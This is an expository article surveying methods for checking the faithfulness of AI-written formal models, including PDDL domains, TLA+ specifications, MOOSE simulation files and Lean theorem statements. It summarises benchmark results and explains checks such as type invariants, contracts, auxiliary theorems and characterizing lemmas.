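With the third mistake, the van can drive only to a place where it already is. The planner finds no plan for any delivery, so somebody will notice. The missing effect is more dangerous. When the van drives to the shop, it arrives there but also remains at the depot. If the only task is to take one box from the depot to the shop, the planner still finds the normal plan: load, drive, unload. The error shows only when a second box has to go the other way:

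```
correct domain:  load 1, drive, unload 1, load 2, drive back, unload 2
faulty domain:   load 1, drive, unload 1, load 2, unload 2 at the depot
```

A planner that looks for the shortest plan will choose the second one, which no real van can carry out. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) found similar gaps in models of household tasks. For example, a language model left out the condition that a robot must hold an object before putting it somewhere. Some of these errors remained in the domain even after a successful trial because the trial did not expose them.

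### Planetarium: solvable but wrong

A language model can also make mistakes in the problem file. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, gave models a finished domain and a description of an initial state and a goal in ordinary language. The models had to write only the problem file. The tasks came from three domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. GPT-4o achieved these results without any extra training:

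| Test | GPT-4o's problem files |
|---|---|
| A parser could read the file | 96.1% |
| A planner could solve the problem | 94.4% |
| The problem was the intended one | 24.8% |

Suppose the description requires two boxes to be at the shop, but the goal in the file includes only one. The file parses and the planner finds a plan, but that plan may leave the other box behind.

Comparing a file with a reference is hard because different files can express the same task. If there are only two blocks, the goal `(on b1 b2)` implies that b2 is on the table, that nothing is on b1 and that the robot's hand is empty. A file that also states these facts has the same goal. Zuo and colleagues wrote a program that adds all such implied facts, turns each problem into a graph of objects and facts, and tests whether the graphs match. They proved that this method gives the right answer.

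The 24.8% probably understates how well GPT-4o understood the tasks. The supplied domains for blocks and balls have no types, but the models often added types to the objects, apparently because they had memorized other versions of these domains. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the added types. A simple automatic check of the problem file against the domain could have caught this kind of error by reporting the types as undeclared.

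These results are now out of date. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, asked six newer models to translate goals that video game testers had written informally. All six were correct more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The task was easier in one respect, because the models wrote only the goal, not the initial state.

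### Writing a whole domain

Writing the actions is more difficult. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Text2World*, tested this on 101 domains. Each description named the predicates and actions but deliberately left out the preconditions and effects, so the model had to infer them. The researchers examined the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had seen two worked examples, by hand:

| Result | Domains |
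|---|---|
| Rejected by the validator | 12 |
| Valid, but with an error of meaning | 65 |
| Correct | 24 |

Only 27% of the 89 valid domains were correct. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because nine of the 91 errors of meaning the researchers counted were superficial differences that changed nothing. If each of these was the only error counted in its domain, 33 domains (37%) were correct.

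Type checking contributed little here. Of the 66 syntax errors, only one was a conflict between a parameter's type and its declaration, and 12 were undeclared types. Of the 91 errors of meaning, 53 were missing or incorrect preconditions and effects, like the missing effect of `drive`. A language model asked to find such errors gave correct verdicts only 55% of the time. Type errors may be more common in other settings. *SPAR* (2025), which generated domains for aerial robots, lists errors in object types among a GPT model's most frequent.

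Better descriptions can reduce errors that the validator misses. When Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions that stated the preconditions and effects, the share of domains that passed the validator after three rounds of correction stayed at 75.2%, but the average score for matching the reference preconditions rose from 56.4 to 65.1 out of 100. On the same benchmark, *Agent2World* (2025) later had several agents with different roles work on each domain. Compared with three rounds of correction, this raised the share of valid domains by 14.9 percentage points and the matching scores by 15.3.

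Matching a reference is still an imperfect test, because two domains can differ in wording but allow the same plans. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, therefore compared the plans. They used eight domains with types, including two that the tested models could not have seen in training. A language model wrote one action at a time, with up to five attempts to satisfy a parser, and a program assembled the actions into a domain. For each of five test problems, a planner then produced up to 100 plans in the reference domain and up to 100 in the generated one. A validator checked every plan in the other domain:

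```
score = ½ × (share of reference plans that work in the generated domain
           + share of generated plans that work in the reference domain)
```

The delivery van example shows why both directions matter. Every plan for the correct domain also works in the domain with the missing effect, so the first share is 100%. But if we compare only the shortest plans for the task with two boxes, none of the faulty domain's plans work in the correct one, so the second share is 0% and the score is 50%.

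Each model made 20 attempts at each of the eight domains:

| Model | Average score | Perfect scores | Average score with feedback | Perfect scores with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 44% | 13 of 160 | 48% | 18 of 160 |
| GPT-5 nano | 46% | 30 of 160 | 66% | 43 of 160 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 17 of 160 | 71% | 34 of 160 |

So the output parsed, but without feedback only 8% to 19% of the attempts achieved a perfect score. Even for blocks, one of the best-known planning domains, GPT-5 mini succeeded in four of 20 attempts.

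The feedback in the last two columns identifies either a correct plan that fails in the model's domain or a necessary action that the model's own plans skip. With this feedback, GPT-5 mini achieved a perfect score at least once in every domain. But the feedback comes from the reference domain, which somebody modelling a new system doesn't have. They may know a few plans that ought to work, but such plans won't expose the van that is in two places, because every correct plan also works in the faulty domain. GPT-5 nano seems to have had a one-sided problem of this kind in the checkers domain, where it averaged exactly 50% with feedback and never achieved a perfect score.

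GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini are small versions of GPT-5, and stronger models would probably do better. A perfect score does not prove that two domains are equivalent, since it covers only five problems. *PDDLCoder* (2026), which generates the domain and problem files together and tests the plans by executing them, explicitly does not claim equivalence.

### Type correctness as an invariant in TLA+

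A TLA+ specification consists of variables, a condition on their initial values, and actions that change them. It doesn't declare types, so a variable could hold a number in one state and text in the next. Authors usually state the intended types as an *invariant*, a condition that must hold in every reachable state, and by convention name it `TypeOK`.

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, print an AI-written specification of a spinlock, which lets one thread of a program use a resource while the others wait in a loop. The variable `lock_state` records whether a thread has the lock, and `pc` records what each thread is doing. A type invariant for this specification could be:

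```
TypeOK ==
  /\ lock_state \in BOOLEAN
  /\ pc \in [Threads -> {"idle", "trying_blocking", "spinning", "locked"}]
```

The second condition means that `pc` assigns one of the four words to each thread. TLC, the most widely used tool for TLA+, starts from the initial state, tries every possible action, and tests the invariant in each new state.

Suppose a language model writes `"lokced"` instead of `"locked"` in the action that takes the lock. After two steps, a thread has a status that is not on the list, and TLC reports the steps that led there. Without `TypeOK`, the typo could do more harm than a crash, because the safety property of the lock is:

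```
MutualExclusion == Cardinality({t \in Threads : pc[t] = "locked"}) <= 1
```

No thread ever has the status `"locked"` now, so TLC's check that at most one thread has the lock would pass, but only because of the spelling mistake.

A specification can also satisfy `TypeOK` and still be wrong. With two threads, `TypeOK` allows 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 states, but a correct spinlock can reach only 14 of them. If the action that takes the lock doesn't test whether it is free, both threads can become `"locked"` at the same time. `TypeOK` still holds because `"locked"` is an allowed value for each thread, so detecting the error requires checking `MutualExclusion`.

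Unlike static checking, testing types this way covers only the cases that somebody configures, such as two or three threads, and in a large system TLC may not reach every state. But a type invariant can express conditions that many static type systems can't, such as a counter never exceeding the length of a queue. TLC also catches some type errors without an invariant. For example, it stops with an error when it reaches a comparison between the text `"idle"` and the number 0. Cheng and colleagues name comparisons of incompatible types as a common error in AI-written specifications.

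### SysMoBench stage by stage

Cheng and colleagues asked language models to specify 11 real systems from their source code. The systems range from simple locks in an operating system to protocols that keep several servers consistent. The evaluation has four stages:

1. *Syntax.* A parser checks the specification. If it rejects the whole, it tests each action separately for partial credit.
2. *Execution.* TLC explores the states. The score is the share of actions that take place without an error.
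3. *Conformance.* The researchers record what the real system does and test whether the specification allows the same steps.
4. *Invariants.* TLC tests properties such as mutual exclusion. The benchmark supplies these as templates, and a language model adapts the names to the specification.

The models therefore don't have to invent the safety properties, which makes the last stage easier than real specification work. None of the five spinlock properties the paper lists is a type invariant.

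Each model had five attempts, with up to three rounds of correction, and only the best attempt counted. Etcd, the second system in the table, is a database that uses a protocol named Raft to keep its copies consistent:

| Task | Syntax | Execution | Conformance | Invariants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spinlock, three other models | 100% | 100% | 80% | 86–100% |
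| Etcd, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 25% | 8% | 69% |
| Etcd, Claude Sonnet 4 translating statement by statement | 100% | 67% | 15% | 92% |
| Etcd, three other models | 48–50% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The other models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, failed on Etcd because of errors such as mixing in Python syntax or writing mathematical symbols where TLA+ expects plain characters.

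The 92% score for invariants is hard to interpret without the 15% score for conformance, because a specification that leaves out most of a system's behaviour has few chances to do anything unsafe. The misspelt spinlock is an extreme case. Across the benchmark, the specifications violated only 8.3% of the safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, but 41.9% of the liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. Cheng and colleagues attribute this difference to weak reasoning about time. Missing behaviour could also produce it, because a system that does nothing is safe but never achieves anything.

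Even imperfect specifications can be useful. Cheng and colleagues report that the AI-written ones reproduced known bugs in five of the systems.

### Newer models still recite textbooks

The benchmark team has since tested 11 newer models. In a 2026 article for SIGOPS, a professional association for operating systems researchers, it reports that most score close to 100% on syntax. Execution scores range from 30% to 92%. Average scores are about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants, although Gemini 3.1 reached 81% on invariants. The conformance test now checks each recorded step separately, so these figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

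The team thinks the gap arises because models have seen many TLA+ examples in training and tend to reproduce the textbook version of a protocol instead of specifying the system they were given. When the team asked Claude for a specification of Etcd's code, it wrote one very close to the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper.

Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, contains two errors of this kind. The servers elect a leader by exchanging votes, and a server may change its vote:

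```
server 2 votes for server 1, then for server 3

ZooKeeper keeps:          2 → 3
the specification keeps:  2 → 1  and  2 → 3
```

ZooKeeper overwrites the old vote, but the specification adds the new vote to a set, so a later count can include a vote that server 2 has withdrawn. The set is type-correct as written. A stricter type invariant, requiring exactly one current vote per sender, would have exposed the mistake, but an author who had thought of that condition would probably not have used a set.

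No type could have exposed the other error, because all the values in the specification have the right type. When a ZooKeeper server receives a message from a later round of the election, it first moves to that round and then processes the message. In the specification, a server only accepts messages from the current round or an earlier one, so the specification leaves out this case, which occurs in every election.

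Agents do much better than single models. The team's own agent, Specula, gets full scores for conformance and invariants on all current tasks. The team also considers general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex strong at this work. The averages above therefore describe what a model writes largely unaided and understate the best that current AI can do.

Weaker models still struggle to write valid syntax. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models, mostly open-weight, on 205 specifications described in ordinary language. The highest pass rates were 26.6% of runs for the parser and 8.6% for TLC.

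### Numbers without units

PDDL's types apply to objects such as vans and places. A domain can also contain numbers, such as a battery level or a travel time, but these have no units. Numbers in TLA+ have no units either, and a type invariant usually requires only that a value is a natural number or lies in some range.

Suppose a server holds a lease that lets it alone write to a database for 30 seconds. Afterwards, another server may take over. A language model might write:

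```
LeaseLength == 30                      \* seconds
TypeOK      == elapsed \in Nat         \* milliseconds
Expired     == elapsed >= LeaseLength
```

The specification parses and `TypeOK` holds in every state, but the lease expires after 30 milliseconds, a thousand times too early. Another invariant may catch this, depending on the rest of the specification. If the first server still treats its lease as lasting 30 seconds, TLC can find a state in which two servers write at once. No such state exists if both servers use `Expired`, because they then treat the lease as expiring at the same time. The most promising way to find the error would then be to compare the specification with the real system, whose logs would show leases lasting 30,000 milliseconds.

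Many TLA+ specifications avoid the problem by leaving out clocks and letting a timeout happen at any moment. Any safety property that TLC confirms then holds whatever the timeout's length. This doesn't work for leases, because their safety depends on how much time has passed.

Some tools add units to discrete specifications, but mainly for B and Event-B, two related languages with static types. The tool ProB explores the states of such specifications, much as TLC does for TLA+. ProB's *Tutorial Unit Plugin* describes an extension that lets authors annotate variables with physical units. The extension infers the units of other variables and reports misuse, such as adding two variables with different annotations. *Tutorial Unit Plugin With Rodin* describes the same analysis for Event-B. Both tutorials call the extension a work in progress. The method could also apply to TLA+, since ProB can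 translate TLA+ specifications into B.

*Explicit Modelling of Physical Measures* (2018) instead makes measurements part of the Event-B model itself. Its design goals include detecting the addition of a speed to a temperature and letting modellers compare quantities of the same dimension on different scales without converting them by hand. A lease check written this way would compare 30 seconds with 30 milliseconds correctly rather than just report a conflict.

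None of the PDDL and TLA+ studies described here used this kind of check on AI-written text. *SPAR* counts errors in "numeric usage", but these concern the format and use of numeric operators. We therefore still don't know how often language models confuse units in discrete models.

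## Which further checks catch what types and units miss?

If a language model drops a term from a heat equation, a unit checker still accepts the equation, because the remaining terms have the same dimension. A type checker likewise accepts a theorem that is missing half of its conclusion. Finding such errors requires information about what the author intended, such as a list of equations, a reference statement, a few known facts or a record of earlier mistakes.

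### Reconstructing the equations of a simulation

MOOSE is an open-source program for simulating coupled physical processes, such as heat flow and mechanical stress. Its input files list named parts called *kernels*, and each kernel adds a known term to the equation that MOOSE solves. For the temperature T in a metal rod, three of them are:

```
HeatConductionTimeDerivative    ρ·c·∂T/∂t      heat that warms the material
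HeatConduction                  −k·∂²T/∂x²     heat that spreads along the rod
HeatSource                      −q             heat produced inside the rod
```

MOOSE solves for the temperature at which the terms add up to zero, so anyone who knows which kernels a file contains can write down its equation without running the simulation.

*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic check built on this principle. A language model first reads a description of the problem and lists the intended physics in a *contract*, which covers the equation's terms, the boundary conditions, the starting values, the coefficients, and whether the process changes over time. The model then writes the input file. A program uses a table of kernels to reconstruct the contract that the file encodes, compares it with the intended one, and reports the differences.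 The model gets up to two attempts to correct the file.

In one of the paper's examples, a language model had to simulate how a steel rod heats up, but left out the first kernel. The simulation ran without an error and went straight to the final temperature.

### A small worked score

The comparison also produces a number, the Intent Fidelity Score. Every item in the contract has a weight between 0.5 and 4, depending on how much an error would typically change the physics:

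```
score = 1 − (weight of the failed items / weight of all items)
```

Suppose the left end of a rod has a fixed temperature and air cools the right end. In a simplified contract with the published weights, the time derivative counts 4, heat conduction 3, each boundary condition 2, and the value of the conductivity 1, which makes 12 in total. Three errors from the paper's examples would then give these scores:

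```
no time derivative:                             1 − 4/12 = 0.67
fixed temperature instead of cooling by air:    1 − 2/12 = 0.83
conductivity of 0.3 instead of 3:               1 − 1/12 = 0.92
```

Song and colleagues set the threshold at 0.85, and the model receives a report only if its file scores below that. The file with the wrong conductivity would pass, even though the error makes heat spread through the rod ten times too slowly.

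A missing heat source could also pass, because its weight is only 0.7. In a steady problem with conduction, two boundary conditions and a source, omitting the source still gives a score of 1 − 0.7/7.7, or 0.91, although all the heating it should cause is missing. A reviewer should therefore read the list of differences even when the score is high.

### Results on 220 cases

The benchmark has 220 descriptions, mostly of heat conduction, porous media and solid mechanics. Experts wrote a correct input file for each description, and the final scores compare the generated files with the experts' files. Three language models repaired their files using either MOOSE's error messages or the differences between the contract and the file.

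| Model | Feedback | Ran | Ran and scored at least 0.85 | Ran but scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Error messages | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Error messages | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Error messages | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

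After repair from error messages, 39% to 40% of all cases ran but encoded the wrong physics. With feedback about the equations, 28% to 31% did. Among the files that ran, the share with the wrong physics fell from about half to about a third.

A file counts as having "run" if MOOSE finishes without an error, starts solving before the first error, or shows no error within two seconds. This is a weak criterion, because some of these simulations may have failed later. All three models also have successors, so the difference between the two kinds of feedback is more informative than the absolute rates.

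Error messages can lead a model to delete whatever causes the error. When one file for an elastic solid referred to an undefined material property, the model removed the stress kernels, and the score fell from 0.61 to 0. But such cases seem to be exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.744 without repair and 0.753 after repair from error messages, in slightly different set-ups. As with Lean, most of the wrong files were probably wrong from the start, and the repair only made them run.

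Part of the gain came from writing the contract, before any feedback. In a separate comparison, Sonnet's average score rose from 0.744 to 0.800 when it first listed the intended physics, and to 0.816 when it also received the differences. The weaker DeepSeek V4 Flash benefited more from the feedback, with corresponding averages of 0.599, 0.668 and 0.782.

### What the comparison of equations misses

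A MOOSE kernel often refers to a coefficient by name, while its value stands in a separate block for materials. This is how the paper's example of water seeping through rock defines two of them:

```
prop_names  = 'permeability viscosity'
prop_values = '1e-12 1e-3'
```

Suppose a source gives the permeability as 1 darcy (about 10⁻¹² square metres), and a language model writes `1`. The kernels and boundary conditions are correct, so the score can stay close to 1, but the water flows about a trillion times too fast. If the permeability is the same everywhere, a plot of the pressure would also look right, because the permeability cancels out of this equation.

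Of 766 imperfect first drafts, 12.5% had errors only in coefficients or materials, and these drafts scored 0.94 on average. Song and colleagues therefore added a second score, which measures the share of the reference's coefficients and material properties that the file reproduces. In one set of 220 outputs, 176 had enough information for this comparison, and 32 of those 176 had correct equations but wrong material data.

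Feedback about the equations may even have made the coefficients worse. On the part of the main score that covers coefficients, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.745 with error messages but only 0.633 with feedback about the equations, and the other two models also did worse. The paper doesn't explain this. Possibly the contract led the models to refer to coefficients by name more often, so the program couldn't read the values as numbers. The tolerance is also generous, since a coefficient counts as correct if it is within 10% of the intended value. A speed in yards per second could therefore pass as the same number of metres per second.

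Outside the benchmark there is no expert-written file, and the only reference is the contract that a language model extracted. If the model misreads the description, the file can match a wrong contract perfectly. Using a different model to extract the contract made little difference on average. When GPT-5.4 wrote the contracts for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the score rose from 0.765 to 0.772. Having a person read the contract would probably help more. Even the hardest problem in the benchmark has only ten terms and six boundary conditions, so its contract is quick to read.

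The method works only for software that builds its equations from readable parts. Song and colleagues tried it on four other simulation languages and got encouraging results, but they tested few cases and didn't run the simulations. They expect more difficulty with OpenFOAM, a widely used program for fluid flow, because it doesn't expose its equations in the same form.

### Proving that two statements are equivalent

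In a proof assistant such as Lean, the corresponding test is to try to prove that the generated statement and a trusted reference imply each other. BEq and its variant BEq+ do this with Lean's own proof commands, and Poiroux and colleagues scored translations this way.

Any two true statements imply each other, however little they have in common, so proving two statements equivalent does not by itself show that one correctly translates the other. For example, "There are infinitely many primes" is logically equivalent to "2 + 2 = 4". A practical test must therefore allow only simple proof steps, so that it succeeds only when the two statements are nearly the same. But such a test also rejects correct translations that express the idea differently.

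Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, used a test of this kind on an AI-assisted Lean version of a logic textbook. The test accepts two statements as equivalent if Lean can compute them to the same form or if one limited proof procedure shows that they are equal. It also handles definitions, which BEq+ does not, and accepts `2 * n` where the reference has `n + n`. On 19,072 theorem statements, the test agreed with BEq+ 90.9% of the time. It accepted 1,036 statements that BEq+ rejected and rejected 708 that BEq+ accepted. Since each acceptance rests on a proof, each test evidently rejects hundreds of equivalent statements.

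### Testing a statement against auxiliary theorems

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, replace the single reference with several smaller theorems, which they call *shadows*. Each shadow follows from the intended theorem, and together the shadows imply it. Here is a simple example:

```
intended:   if n is even, then n² is even and n + 1 is odd
shadow 1:   if n is even, then n² is even
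shadow 2:   if n is even, then n + 1 is odd
```

A generated statement passes if it implies every shadow and the shadows together imply it. Both directions are necessary:

| Generated statement | Implies both shadows | Follows from the shadows |
|---|---|---|
| The intended one | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves out "n + 1 is odd" | No | Yes |
| Also assumes that n is greater than 2 | No | Yes |
| Also concludes that n³ is even | Yes | No |

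The last "no" again depends on allowing only simple proofs, because the added conclusion is true. The benchmark's proofs are short scripts that the researchers prepared in advance.

There are 178 problems at postgraduate or research level, each with about four such scripts. A language model drafted the shadows from a reference formalization, and Lean checked that they were complete. The first draft was complete for 85% of the problems, and experts guided the revision of the rest. This took about ten minutes per problem. The tests can then run on any number of outputs.

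Two mathematicians judged the outputs that compiled from six AI agents. The tests agreed with them in 98.8% of cases. That figure needs some context, because only about 18% of the outputs were faithful, so a test that rejected everything would already agree in 82% of cases. The published rates imply the following counts for the 242 outputs, of which 43 were faithful:

| Test | Accepted | Faithful among these | Faithful but rejected |
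|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 242 | 43 | 0 |
| Majority of nine votes from three language models | 17 | 4 | 39 |
| BEq+ | 20 | 8 | 35 |
| Shadows | 40 | 40 | 3 |

Measured by agreement alone, BEq+ (80.6%) and the language models (78.5%) did slightly worse than rejecting everything would have. The shadows are clearly better, although a check with an error rate of up to about 7% could still plausibly make 40 correct acceptances in a row.

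BEq+ accepted 12 unfaithful outputs because it compares only the final theorem, not the definitions behind it. A theorem about congruent numbers could match the reference word for word in a file that defines every number as congruent. In an actual benchmark case from geometry, two Claude models defined "projective" as "proper", which made the theorem that every projective map is proper true by definition. Not every proper map is projective, and the shadows exposed the error because one of them requires something that only projective maps have.

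BEq+ does better on short statements with no new definitions. When the small model Llama 3.1 8B translated ProofNet's exercises, 89% of the translations BEq+ accepted were faithful, and BEq+ accepted 65% of the faithful ones. The shadows matched every expert judgement there.

The shadows rejected three faithful outputs because their auxiliary definitions had different names from those in the reference, and the name-matching program failed to connect them. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the model a template with fixed names. A bigger limitation is that the shadows come from the reference, so a mistake in the reference carries over to the tests. Han and colleagues withdrew one problem from their benchmark for this reason and left out the 31% of ProofNet's exercises whose references had known faults.

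The two directions also help to locate an error. The strongest agent, Claude Opus 4.8 with a set of tools for Lean, produced 110 outputs that compiled:

```
20   passed both directions
20   followed from the shadows but did not imply all of them
 5   implied all the shadows but did not follow from them
65   passed neither direction
```

Among outputs that passed only one direction, statements that were too weak outnumbered those that were too strong by four to one, so a reviewer should look first for missing conclusions and extra assumptions.

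One output that failed in both directions concerned Brahmagupta's formula for the area of a quadrilateral whose corners lie on a circle. The intended theorem is about the area of the shape. The model's version introduces a number K, assumes that K equals a certain sum involving two of the angles, and proves the formula for K. The sum does equal the area, but nothing in the statement connects K with the shape. The formalized physics of Meadows and colleagues lost its content in the same way when an assumption replaced an integral.

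### Lemmas that pin down a definition

Someone who formalizes a new system usually has no complete reference to check it against, but often knows a few facts that a correct definition must satisfy. Krippendorf and colleagues list comparison with established results as one way to judge whether a formal statement expresses the intended physics. Such a comparison can be written as a *characterizing lemma*, a small theorem showing that a definition reproduces a known value, limiting case or symmetry.

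For the kinetic energy K of a particle with mass m and velocity v, three lemmas are enough:

```
K(t·m, v) = t · K(m, v)       twice the mass, twice the energy
K(m, t·v) = t² · K(m, v)      twice the speed, four times the energy
K(2, 3)   = 9                 one known value
```

The first two imply that K(m, v) = m · v² · K(1, 1). The third then gives 9 = 18 · K(1, 1), so K(1, 1) is ½ and only ½mv² remains. Without any one of the three, a wrong definition could pass:

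| Wrong definition | The lemma it violates |
|---|---|
| ¼ · m² · v² | The first |
| ½ · m · v · abs(v), which is negative for motion to the left | The second, for t = −1 |
| m · v² | The third, because it gives 18 |

A dimension check would reject only the first of these, and only if the author had declared dimensions for mass and velocity. The lemmas work even with plain real numbers, and they would also reject the version with v⁴.

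Limiting cases are useful when a new definition extends an old one. At low speeds, the kinetic energy in special relativity must approach ½mv². Here are three candidates, where γ is a factor that is 1 at rest and grows with speed:

```
(γ − 1)·m·c²     correct
γ·m·c²           approaches m·c² at low speed, so the lemma fails
½·γ·m·v²         approaches ½·m·v², so the lemma holds
```

The last formula is still wrong. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, it gives an energy 28% too low. Checking a limit tests a definition only near that limit, so another lemma has to test it at high speed.

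A required relation can also show that the objects have the wrong type. If a language model declares the position q and momentum p of a quantum particle as complex numbers, as in one of the problems from Meadows and colleagues, nobody can prove the lemma qp − pq = i, because qp − pq is always 0 for complex numbers.

The method also suits safety specifications. For the drone that must stay below 400 feet, or about 122 metres, two lemmas are useful:

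```
a drone at 100 metres satisfies the limit
a drone at 200 metres violates the limit
```

If the specification says `altitude ≤ 400` and the model measures altitude in metres, the second lemma cannot be proved. The failed proof reveals the unit error even when a tool treats the bare 400 as metres. The second example matters more than the first, because a specification that permits everything would satisfy the first.

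The expected values must come from somewhere other than the definition. A language model that wrongly defines kinetic energy as mv² may also write the lemma K(2, 3) = 18 and prove it. A person or a textbook should therefore supply the expected values, while the model can safely write the proofs. Another check is to define the same quantity in two independent ways and prove that the definitions agree, for example by also defining kinetic energy as the work needed to accelerate the particle from rest to its current speed. Krippendorf and colleagues value such proofs for their physical insight as well, because the proofs show under which assumptions two formulations match.

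Once a lemma is in a library, Lean rechecks it whenever the library is rebuilt. If someone changes the definition, the old proof will usually fail, so the lemma also protects against new errors.

### Turning past mistakes into a checklist

Feng and colleagues' project shows how a team can learn from unforeseen errors. Claude and GPT models did most of the translation of the logic textbook into about 85,000 lines of Lean. Experts spent roughly six person-months on the project and directly rewrote about 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

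One of these errors concerned a rule that lets a proof pass from a statement about y to a statement about every number. The rule is valid only if the proof has assumed nothing special about y. The textbook gives this condition at the very end of a long definition, and the agent left it out, which would permit the following step:

```
assume:      y is even
conclude:    every number is even
```

Lean accepted the definition, and the earlier reviews missed the error. It showed up when an agent repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem about the rule. The agent could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong, and an expert then traced the problem to the missing condition.

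When several attempts to prove a statement fail, the project therefore uses a program to try to disprove it with a counterexample. If the program succeeds, the statement goes back for review. The team does not measure quality by the number of unfinished proofs, because it prefers a faithful statement without a proof to a proved statement with the wrong meaning.

Over time, Feng and colleagues identified 13 classes of faithfulness failure in work that the project had first accepted and later withdrawn. For each class, they recorded a sign to look for and a way to fix it. Reviewers must go through the whole list, and the team extends it when a new kind of failure appears. The paper describes five of the classes. One concerns a construction specific to logic, and simple examples can illustrate the other four:

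| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | "Some object exists" replaces a claim about a particular object | "A sorted list exists" instead of "this program's output is sorted" |
| L4 | The claim that something exists is trivially true | "Some state is reachable from s", when s counts as reachable from itself |
| L12 | The definition admits objects for which the theorem fails | A particle with mass −2 and speed 3 has a kinetic energy of −9 |
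| L13 | An added hypothesis removes the counterexample but narrows the claim | The theorem now covers only particles at rest |

The last two classes show why the list needs checks for both missing assumptions and excessive ones. A counterexample search finds the particle with negative mass. The right repair is to require a positive mass, but a model could also make the proof succeed by assuming that the velocity is zero. The project therefore also checks after a repair that the new statement isn't narrower than the textbook's.

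One script in the project automates some of these tests, flagging missing cases, trivially true theorems, and functions that merely return their input. Other tests, such as comparing a hypothesis with the textbook, still need a reader. Feng and colleagues don't report how many errors the list has caught, and its 13 classes come from a single book. Teams in other fields would need their own lists. For LAMMPS scripts, a useful first entry would be an impact speed of thousands of ångströms per picosecond, which usually means someone entered the value in metres per second.

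### Choosing between the checks

The checks differ most in what somebody has to supply before they can run:

| Check | Trusted reference | Cost | Errors it catches | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed equations | A contract that lists the intended physics | Low per file, once a table of kernels exists | Missing or extra terms, wrong boundary conditions | Wrong material values, a misread description |
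| Equivalence proof | A complete formal statement | Low per statement | Differences from the reference's final theorem | Wrong definitions behind the theorem |
| Auxiliary theorems | A complete formalization and its shadows | About ten minutes per problem, then low | Missing and added claims, and many wrong definitions | Errors in the reference |
| Characterizing lemmas | A few known facts | One short proof per fact | Wrong factors, exponents, signs and units | Anything that no lemma tests |
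| Checklist of past failures | The source text | A reviewer's time for every result | Mistakes of a known kind | Mistakes of a new kind |

Equivalence proofs and auxiliary theorems are most useful for benchmarks, where researchers test many outputs against the same reference. They could also help an engineer who translates a validated model into another formal language, since the old version can serve as the reference. For a new world model or specification, writing a complete reference would mean doing the formalization twice.

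Asking a language model to judge the result requires no reference. In the study by Han and colleagues, where the judges did see a reference, nine votes cost about 16 cents per statement, and the majority recognised only four of the 43 faithful outputs. Newer models may do better, but a short contract or a handful of lemmas also costs little and leaves a record that a domain expert can check without reading the code.
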